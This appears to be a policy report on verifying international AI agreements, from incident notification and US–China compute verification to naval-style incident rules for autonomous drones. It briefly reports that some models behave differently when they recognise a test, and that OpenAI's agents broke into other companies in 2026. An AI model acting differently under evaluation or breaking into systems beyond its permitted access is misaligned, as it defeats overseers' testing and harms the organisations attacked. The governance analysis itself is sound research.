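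Reliable evidence is also harder to obtain for AI than for climate change. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes test results less reliable. Any country can measure carbon dioxide in the air with its own instruments, but the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. Better scientific assessments alone will not provide the data those companies hold.

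States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it knows how much missing material should cause alarm. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but no number of chips corresponds to a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation a developer needs. Inspectors also cannot track a finished model as they would a container of plutonium, because someone can copy it and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Other ways to inspect a data centre or a training run are far less mature than nuclear accounting.

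Ownership is easier to deal with. A government that signs an agreement with the IAEA can order its power companies to admit inspectors, and the United States or China could pass a law giving AI inspectors the same access. Protecting AI companies' secrets during an inspection would be harder.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons get help with civil nuclear technology and learn whether their neighbours are building bombs. An AI agency could offer computing power or access to models in return for inspections. Many governments would welcome that, but they can already download good Chinese models without joining an agency. Restricted chips and the strongest closed models would be a better incentive, if the United States were willing to share them through an agency.

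The United States and China, the two leading countries, would mainly gain reassurance about each other from an international AI agency. Nuclear inspections offer little precedent for this, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its main obligations on countries without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily and only at sites they choose. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have limited access to the two countries that produce almost all frontier models and full access to countries that have none. If it reported a violation to the Security Council, as the IAEA can, the United States or China could veto any response.

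A more promising nuclear precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A country that has an accident must warn others if radiation could cross its borders and harm them, and the IAEA passes the warnings on. The convention did not require governments to agree on new inspections. An AI version would give Bengio, Altman and Amodei much of what they asked the Security Council for. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which the EU, California and New York have not done, and they could report only what companies had noticed and told them. The United States and China have already reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, so the idea does not depend on Washington accepting a new global agency.

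## Verifying a US–China agreement on frontier AI

A limit on frontier AI would demand much more of the United States and China than an agreement to report incidents, which only requires a government to pass on what it learns. Each country would have to show the other that it was not secretly breaking the limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how far the two countries could do this. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has twelve authors, including Chinese, American and British scholars. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that both countries would have to find them acceptable.

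The US and China have no agreement limiting frontier AI yet. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two governments were still exploring an alert system for AI incidents. Most of this section therefore discusses verification tools for an agreement that has not been negotiated.

### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

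Two honest inspectors could visit the same laboratory and disagree about whether it met a goal such as "keep people in control of AI research". Before anyone can verify such a goal, negotiators have to turn it into a claim that some observation could prove false. Shih and colleagues address this step before they discuss methods.

If both governments wanted to stop AI agents from building stronger models faster than people can follow, they might agree that only models that have passed certain safety tests may do AI research. For one data centre, the claim to verify could be that its 20,000 chips ran only model M from 1 March to 31 May. Inspectors would count the chips and obtain a fingerprint of M, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. They would then compare samples of the data centre's output with what M produces, and a single sample that M could not have produced would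 refute the claim.

The first column below lists three claims from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success.

| Claim | What would refute it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These chips run finished models and train none | Heavy traffic between chips, of the kind that training needs | What the models are working on |
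| The model on these chips has passed certain tests | Output that the tested model would not produce | Whether the tests measure the right things |
| Training follows the agreed code and data | A rerun of part of the training that gives a different result | Training on other chips |

A rule that restricted only training could miss a good deal of what worries people, because AI development also depends on running models, which engineers call inference. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks, and those attempts are inference. AI agents that write training code for the next model also run on inference.

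A claim can also be easy to check but cover the wrong activity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, but MIRI's Aaron Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. The same chips and similar software can train a model to predict protein structures or to write malicious code.

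### Oversight-based verification

The oldest approach is to send inspectors to laboratories and data centres to read logs and purchase records and question staff. China has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so foreign inspection would not be wholly new to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Documents and interviews provide some of the missing information. An inspector who stayed for months, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, might notice that a good team had moved to an undeclared project.

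The more access inspectors have, the more secrets they learn. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, and METR does not work for a rival government. It is hard to imagine OpenAI giving the same access to a Chinese official, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one, since one conversation about training methods could save a competitor months of research.

The governments could use inspectors from third countries, although few countries have people with the right skills. They could also let each country inspect its own companies and share the findings. That would expose very little, but each government would then have to trust the government it was trying to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' science advisers, similarly says that companies' reports on themselves do not replace external verification.

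The UN brief also lists whistleblower protection as a verification method. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and purchasing staff, any of whom might disclose it. But either country could prosecute an employee for giving a rival government details of a secret project. An agreement would have to make it legal to speak to inspectors, and employees would have to trust their government not to punish them for doing so. If it did, Americans could at least turn to a free press, but Chinese employees could not, so this method would probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

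### Proof-based verification

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without revealing the secrets in it. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party only the result, along with proof that it used that program and genuine data.

Inspectors could check a training run by having parts of it rerun. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to show that it used the agreed code and data. It divides the run into 10,000 segments, saves the model's state at the end of each, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each saved state as it goes. It can't change a saved state later without changing the fingerprint. The inspectors then choose 300 segments at random. A computer that both sides trust, and that never leaves the developer's building, reruns those segments and reports only whether the results match.

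If the developer had faked 1 per cent of the segments, the chance that all 300 checked segments would pass would be about 0.99^300, or 5 per cent. The inspectors would therefore catch the fraud about 95 times in 100 after repeating only 3 per cent of the work, and they would never see the weights. Two chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the computer comparing the results has to allow small differences while still rejecting a different run.

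Chips with confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, can also sign a statement of which program they ran while keeping the data encrypted from everyone else on the machine. The Oxford researchers say this already works on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive, but they expect the most sensitive ones to need serious investment in data-centre security first.

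Each side can trust a chip's signature only as far as it trusts the chipmaker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. American officials would hardly be more willing to accept a signature from a Huawei chip.

Proof-based methods reveal less information than inspections do, and they have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and says the developer should not be the only one to hold them.

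The main weakness is that a proof covers only the computation that someone submits. A developer could prove that ten training runs followed the rules and not disclose an eleventh.

### Infrastructure-based verification

To rule out an eleventh run, inspectors have to account for the hardware. They would keep a register of chips and monitor the electricity, heat and network traffic flowing in and out of them. The measuring equipment can be part of the chip or a separate device that inspectors attach.

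Network traffic is especially helpful for telling whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Chips that answer questions can work in smaller groups with less traffic between them. Inspectors can monitor this traffic with a network tap, which copies what passes through a cable. They may also ask for proof that a machine's memory has been wiped, so that it cannot hold a second, undeclared model.

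Amodo is testing a recomputation system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is better than having a firm test its own product. But a rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, and the run described in the next part of this section needs 29,000.

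Researchers are fairly optimistic about closing that gap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers from Oxford and many other institutions, concludes that states could check compliance with many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, and that they will probably be able to do so for rules on large data centres within a few years.

Companies may object less to monitoring hardware than to inspectors, because the hardware reveals little about how a model works, but armed forces may object more. A register of data centres would show a rival where they are, how much power they need and how busy they are, which the rival could use to choose targets. A monitoring device that a rival helped to build could also be used to spy inside the country's most valuable computer network.

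### What a run of 10^26 operations leaves behind

Inspectors can express a training run in chip-days, the work that one chip does in a day. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, on chips that perform at most 10^15 operations a second. That is about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run takes

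10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

At 86,400 seconds a day, that is about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so half as many chips would be enough. The number of chip-days is the same whether the developer uses many chips briefly or fewer for longer, and whether the chips are in one building or ten.

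A run of this size is hard to hide completely. Someone has to order and deliver 29,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, they draw 29 megawatts, about three times the power at which satellites can reliably spot a site. Over 100 days they use about 70 gigawatt-hours. After the run ends, the heat is gone, but there is still evidence in invoices, meter readings and what the people who worked on it know.

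None of this is suspicious in itself, because a company that serves a popular chatbot leaves much the same traces. The run is also small compared with a large country's total computing power. A country with a million such chips has 365 million chip-days a year, of which the run uses 0.8 per cent. Inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the country's chip time could still miss the entire run.

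Hidden chips make this worse. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the world's frontier AI chips to a company. If they were as fast as the chips in this example, 1 per cent of them could finish the run in about 64 days. Inspectors would therefore need a good register of chips before they could learn much from watching the declared ones. It is much easier to start a register at the factory than to reconstruct one years later.

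### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A limit of 10^26 operations would also weaken as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability and used it to estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, faster than earlier work had found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relied on an older estimate of threefold a year.

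If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips if gains are only threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 1,100 |

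At the sixfold rate, the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after seven months, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. At the threefold rate this takes just under a year, so the disagreement over the exact rate changes the timing by only a few months. Hardware improvements add to the problem more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, and warns that algorithms could improve even faster once AI automates the research.

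The two governments could keep lowering the limit, but at the sixfold rate they would have to halve it about every four and a half months to hold the permitted capability constant. After three years the rule would apply to anyone with 130 chips, including many universities and hospitals. Kaplan found that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 operations, which suggests that a limit at that level would already be too high to stop progress at the frontier.

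The longer an agreement lasts, the more algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit on chips. Over six months, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.4, and the same capability still needs nearly 12,000 chips. A short pause could therefore rely on a fixed limit, but a ten-year agreement could do so only if it also slowed the research that improves algorithms.

### When cheating does not pay

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation, only enough of them to make cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from a violation that nobody discovers, and L the loss if others discover it. Cheating does not pay when

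pL > (1 − p)G.

If a government gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent for the expected loss to outweigh the expected gain. Inspectors could therefore miss almost four in five violations and still deter a government that weighed the odds rationally.

Several weak verification methods can be fairly strong in combination. Researchers have described six largely independent ways to check an AI agreement. One uses security features inside chips, two use attached devices and three depend on people. If each had a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation, there would be a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^6) that at least one of the six would catch it. The chance would be lower if the same deception defeated several methods at once.

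The calculation is very sensitive to G and L, which nobody can measure. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military lead might put the gain at 100, and the chance of detection would then have to exceed 71 per cent. The loss is just as uncertain, since it depends on whether the other side would respond by imposing sanctions, starting a race of its own, or sending a diplomatic note.

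The formula also assumes that a cheater who is caught gains nothing, which is doubtful with AI because a government could hand over the chips and keep a copy of the model. If it keeps the whole gain either way, cheating is deterred only when pL exceeds G. For a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, that raises the required chance of detection only slightly, to 25 per cent. For a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Discovering a training run in its first month is therefore much more valuable than discovering it after it ends, and yearly inspections would be nearly useless against a run of 100 days.

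Scholars disagree about how tempting cheating would be. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School makes this conditional on each side being confident enough that the other is constrained too. If each government would rather hold back as long as the other does, G is close to zero and inspections mainly have to reassure them. That preference is plausible for anyone who thinks the winner of a race could lose control of its own AI.

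In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and inspections without penalties achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies this way, and some American critics of arms control see the governments similarly. They expect China to sign an agreement intending to break it, while American courts enforce it strictly against American companies. This objection is strong against an agreement that rests on promises, but weaker if cheating would probably be detected, because a government that planned to cheat would then have good reason not to sign.

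### False alarms

Every method that catches violations will also sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Their method detects 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the sites that comply. On average it produces

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms
- 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false alarms

Only about 15 per cent of alarms (0.9 out of 5.85) are real. Even if all 100 sites complied, more than 99 rounds out of 100 would produce at least one false alarm. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would soon abandon the agreement, and a government that had seen dozens of false alarms might ignore a real violation.

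A follow-up check makes alarms much more reliable. If inspectors re-examine the suspicious sites with an independent method that has the same error rates, about 77 per cent of the remaining alarms are real, but the inspectors catch 81 per cent of violations instead of 90. The second method has to work differently from the first, because a backup generator that distorts the power monitor's reading once will distort it again.

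This is one reason to combine the three approaches. A power reading could prompt a request for a cryptographic proof, and a failed proof could prompt a site visit. Foreign inspectors would then never visit most companies. The agreement would also have to set a deadline for sites to respond, since a developer that can delay a visit for three months can finish its training run.

A lower compute limit covers more sites and so produces more false alarms. With 1,000 sites and still only one violator, the same method would raise about 50 false alarms a round, and fewer than 2 per cent of all alarms would be real.

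### From an open letter to a ban on research

The most modest of the current proposals would impose no limits yet. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, AI workers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI development. By the next day more than 1,200 had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

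Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories want to prepare for a slowdown and are not calling for one now. Their reason is that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company can pause, but only for as long as it thinks it can accept the delay. For example, Axios reports that Sam Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

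The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day after their game-theory article, Martin and Kelly go further and argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. Such constraints would put real limits on companies without necessarily stopping them, and they fit claims such as "this model passed these tests before anyone used it for research".

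MIRI's proposal is the most ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. People could keep using current AI applications. Because the parties would not trust each other, verification is central to the plan.

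| Proposal | What it would restrict | Whom inspectors would watch |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| Martin and Kelly | How companies develop and deploy frontier AI | Frontier developers |
| MIRI's agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | Owners of chips, and researchers |

The ban on research is meant to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, small training runs would soon be able to produce dangerous models, even if large runs were banned. People who want to stop superintelligence for decades therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

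Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country would create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to banned topics and penalises those who break the ban. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it. International inspectors could interview people who used to work on banned topics, monitor where they live and whom they work for, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

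The ban would have to cover people in neighbouring fields as well as frontier AI developers, because a mathematician who had never worked for an AI company might find the next efficient training method. Supporters can argue that the ban would affect few people. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. The number of people in neighbouring fields is far larger.

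Surveillance of researchers is the weakest part of the plan. In a democracy, scientists tracked for what they know would probably challenge the surveillance in court. In an authoritarian country, the treaty would give the police an internationally approved reason to watch people they might want to watch anyway. The method may also lose its value just when it matters most, because inspectors learn nothing from the whereabouts of former employees if AI agents do the research. METR already finds that Anthropic's models speed up the company's research.

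A time-limited agreement on large data centres avoids most of these problems. It would not satisfy MIRI, since it would only buy time. But the governments could check compliance with methods that already exist in some form, and they would learn whether those methods worked before deciding on anything permanent.

### Testing the methods before an agreement

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for a joint trial of verification methods. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 they ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments then settled the rules for measurement, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

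Amodo cites this experiment as a model for AI, and Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both trust. American and Chinese engineers could start with equipment that holds no secrets, such as a few racks running an openly downloadable model. Each side would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it. They would need to test both Nvidia and Huawei chips, because an agreement that worked only on American hardware would leave a growing part of China's computing capacity unchecked.

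Such a test would produce measured rates of detection and false alarm to replace the invented ones in the examples above, without exposing any frontier model or committing either government to a limit. The Soviet and American governments took 16 years after signing to agree on a method of measurement. If the sixfold estimate is right, a two-year delay would shrink the training run that inspectors have to find from 29,000 chips to about 800.

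## Proposals for a military incidents agreement

Several researchers want an agreement for drones and other military systems that use machine learning, similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was following the rules.

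### The 1972 agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs ran the talks as a practical matter and kept politics out of them.

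Under the agreement, a ship that shadows another must keep far enough away not to endanger it. Ships may not disrupt the other navy's formations, simulate attacks or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Ships manoeuvring close together use international signals, and the two navies added their own signalling system in the first year. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their officers meet once a year to go through the complaints.

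The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons, which helps to explain why the navies could conclude it so quickly. A limit would have required them to count each other's forces and argue about which navy was giving up more. A rule about distance restricts both navies roughly equally, and breaches are visible on radar. A captain who breaks the rule can also expect the other navy to do the same next time. Having fewer ships would not have solved the problem either, because a single ship that seems to be starting an attack can cause a crisis.

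### How well it worked

The number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012). Some of that fall may be due to the general improvement in relations in the early 1970s, so the years when relations were bad provide better evidence of the agreement's effect.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two more soon afterwards. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow in May as planned. The Americans turned down the usual sightseeing,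 and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

According to American accounts, the reviews also changed how both navies behaved. In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed the way its planes approached Soviet bombers. Later that year the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy harassed the ships searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American fleet commander as saying that the harassment ended after a protest under the agreement.

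Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

The agreement could not stop deliberate provocation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea on purpose, because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. An article in Lawfare links the rise in such incidents to worsening political relations.

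The United States and China have had less success. Their 1998 maritime agreement kept many of the 1972 provisions but left out the special signals, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. They added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the incidents continued. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the 1972 agreement more closely and gives a plausible reason for the difference. Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. If China thinks an American ship has no right to be somewhere, a rule about how to pass it safely does not settle the dispute.

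### Extending the rules to autonomous systems

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They argued that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous boat follows its program. Language models have since become much better at interpreting such orders, but a rival still can't tell from outside how the boat has interpreted them. If a boat loses its radio link, its owner also can't call it back, even after a ceasefire.

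The 1972 agreement does not clearly cover uncrewed boats, since it defines a warship as having a crew and an aircraft as "manned". Horowitz and Scharre suggest new rules for encounters involving these boats, along with several other measures.

| Measure | Misreading it should prevent | What a state reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | A rival will take any risk to get ahead | General principles |
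| Exchange on testing | A rival is rushing out untested systems | Its test procedures, and perhaps weaknesses |
| Rules for autonomous boats and aircraft | A sudden turn is the start of an attack | How its systems behave at close range |
| Marking | A person ordered what a machine did | Which vehicles are autonomous |
| Areas free of autonomous systems | A stray drone is a deliberate incursion | Where it does not use them |
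| Human control of nuclear weapons | A machine could launch a nuclear strike | Part of its launch procedure |

Norms are the easiest measure to adopt. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A rival learns little from such a list. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that a government that visibly ignores its own principles damages both the norm and its own credibility.

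Exchanges on testing address a possible race to the bottom, in which each military cuts its tests short because it thinks the other is doing so. A state can describe its procedures without publishing results, as the United States already does with its legal reviews of new weapons. A successful exchange would also make the rival's weapons more reliable, which would be a disadvantage in a war. But in peacetime, when both sides' drones meet regularly and neither government wants to fight, a rival with reliable weapons seems clearly safer than one with accident-prone weapons.

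The rules for boats and aircraft are closest to the 1972 agreement. They share its advantage of governing behavior, which other navies can watch even though they cannot read a drone's code. For example, every state could declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If all of them kept to this, nobody would shoot first. But a boat programmed to follow the rule would still fire first if it mistook a flare for gunfire.

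A rule also has to leave the weapon useful. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare required warships to stop merchant ships and provide for the safety of their crews. Submarines had to surface to do this, which exposed them to attack, so their commanders stopped complying.

Marking is less promising. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath, but a lamp that means "autonomous" doesn't prove that a boat is autonomous, because it could be under remote control. Many systems also switch between modes, and Horowitz and Scharre point out that even operators have misunderstood which mode their own system was in. A radio signal would also give away the boat's position.

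Areas free of autonomous systems have a precedent in another US–Soviet treaty, the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), which provides for "Special Caution Areas". Such exclusions would be most useful in disputed waters, but a state that withdrew its drones from those waters might seem to weaken its claim to them. States are more likely to agree to exclude autonomous systems from airline routes and existing demilitarised zones.

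Horowitz and Scharre suggest that people keep control of every nuclear launch decision and that states put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might still want automatic retaliation, as the Soviet Union did when it built its Perimeter system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident they could retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI.

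### Later additions to the list

In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley held a workshop on foundation models, which armed forces had begun to adopt. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, watermarks, joint attempts to break models, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and tests. Many of these would need both companies and governments to take part.

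Watermarks are meant to stop a fake from causing a crisis. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. If governments marked all the AI-generated material they used in diplomacy, others could trace it to its source. However, saving an image as a JPEG can remove some watermarks, and a government that wants to deceive will not add one.

System cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, could help outsiders understand an accident. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly identified the plane as civilian but trusted the *Vincennes*'s more advanced Aegis system over his own judgement. Shoker and colleagues therefore want military system cards to cover the risk that people rely too much on a system. They concede that rivals would find the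 cards hard to check, and that states may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

The participants also disagreed about what counts as an incident. A model might unexpectedly help design a toxin, or someone might use an ordinary model for mass disinformation, and the two cases call for different responses. It was unclear why a state would report either.

In May 2024, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, asked a group of governments how acceptable they found various measures and how much they expected from each. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) gives the average scores on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

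| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks on how incidents could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Joint principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| UN expert group on confidence-building | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The group was small and Puscas does not claim that it represents all states, so score differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. But the governments clearly preferred a document each could write alone to a new UN body. Military talks scored well on both measures, which is encouraging because the annual reviews were the most useful part of the 1972 agreement.

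### If two uncrewed boats collide

Suppose two rival countries, Northland and Southland, patrol a disputed strait with armed uncrewed boats. At six in the morning, a Northland boat is following a Southland boat at 200 metres. The Southland boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing net. The Northland boat's model had predicted that the Southland boat would go straight, and the two collide. The Southland boat sinks. The Northland boat loses its radio link, so it circles the spot as programmed.

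| Time | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 06:05 | Southland sees that its boat has vanished and a Northland boat is circling the spot | The Northland boat shows the agreed light for "no contact with operator" |
| 06:30 | Southland sends a frigate, and Northland sends two to protect its boat | Northland reports a collision through the navies' channel and gives no cause yet |
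| 09:00 | A fisherman's video spreads online, and Southland's government calls the collision an attack | Both governments announce a collision and keep their warships five miles away |
| 14:00 | Both navies want the wreck, and their frigates block each other | Each navy recovers its own boat undisturbed |
| 20:00 | Northland suspects a software fault but says nothing | Northland suspends this type of boat in the strait, and the navies exchange records of course and speed |

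With crewed ships, the captains could have spoken by radio within a minute, and both would have had sailors to rescue. Uncrewed boats put no lives at risk, so the governments can stay calm more easily. But they leave no witnesses, and the wreck is valuable because it contains the other side's software. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. A rule about who may recover a wreck would therefore be more useful for uncrewed boats than for the ships of 1972.

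Some of the other steps come from exercises that UNIDIR ran at five regional meetings in 2025, in which participants had to respond after an AI system caused unintended harm. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that they suggested suspending the system at once, sending in a forensic team, talking to neighbouring states and possibly holding a joint investigation. The joint investigation may be the hardest to arrange, because when participants chose safeguards for systems they might buy, independent review by outsiders consistently got few votes.

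Even with an agreement, Southland would not know on the first day whether the collision was an accident, because the course records show what the boats did but not why. An article in Lawfare observes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and a government that rams a rival on purpose can easily blame the software. But that excuse becomes less believable each time it is used. A yearly review would show whether Northland's boats had one such fault or four in the same strait, much as the reviews of the 1980s revealed patterns of harassment.

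Southland could abuse the agreement too. If every collision led Northland to withdraw its boats, Southland could stage collisions to clear the strait. A suspension would need a short time limit, perhaps 72 hours.

Most collisions of this kind would probably not lead to war even without an agreement, since governments can choose to ignore the loss of a machine. An agreement matters most when relations are already so bad that each side expects an attack.

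### Why software is harder than ships

A navy can count a rival's destroyers from satellite images, but it cannot count copies of a program. The same boat might carry a simple autopilot or a model that selects targets. A country could install new software on 500 boats overnight without changing anything its rival can see.

Model updates also make experience less useful. American officers who had watched a Soviet destroyer for ten years had a fair idea of how it would behave. But if Northland retrains its boats' model in March, what Southland learned about those boats in February may no longer apply.

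Tests don't fully solve this. Suppose Northland's boats pass 1,000 test encounters without a dangerous error. If the true error rate were 0.3 per cent, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997^1000). With 5,000 encounters a year, that rate would produce about 15 dangerous errors a year. The calculation also assumes that real encounters resemble the tests. A model trained in clear weather may fail in fog, and Northland cannot test its boats against Southland's software, which it does not have.

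Two simple programs can produce absurd results together even when each works as intended. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs, each reacting to the other's price, raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. Two boats, each programmed to respond to a close approach by moving closer, could escalate in a similar way much faster.

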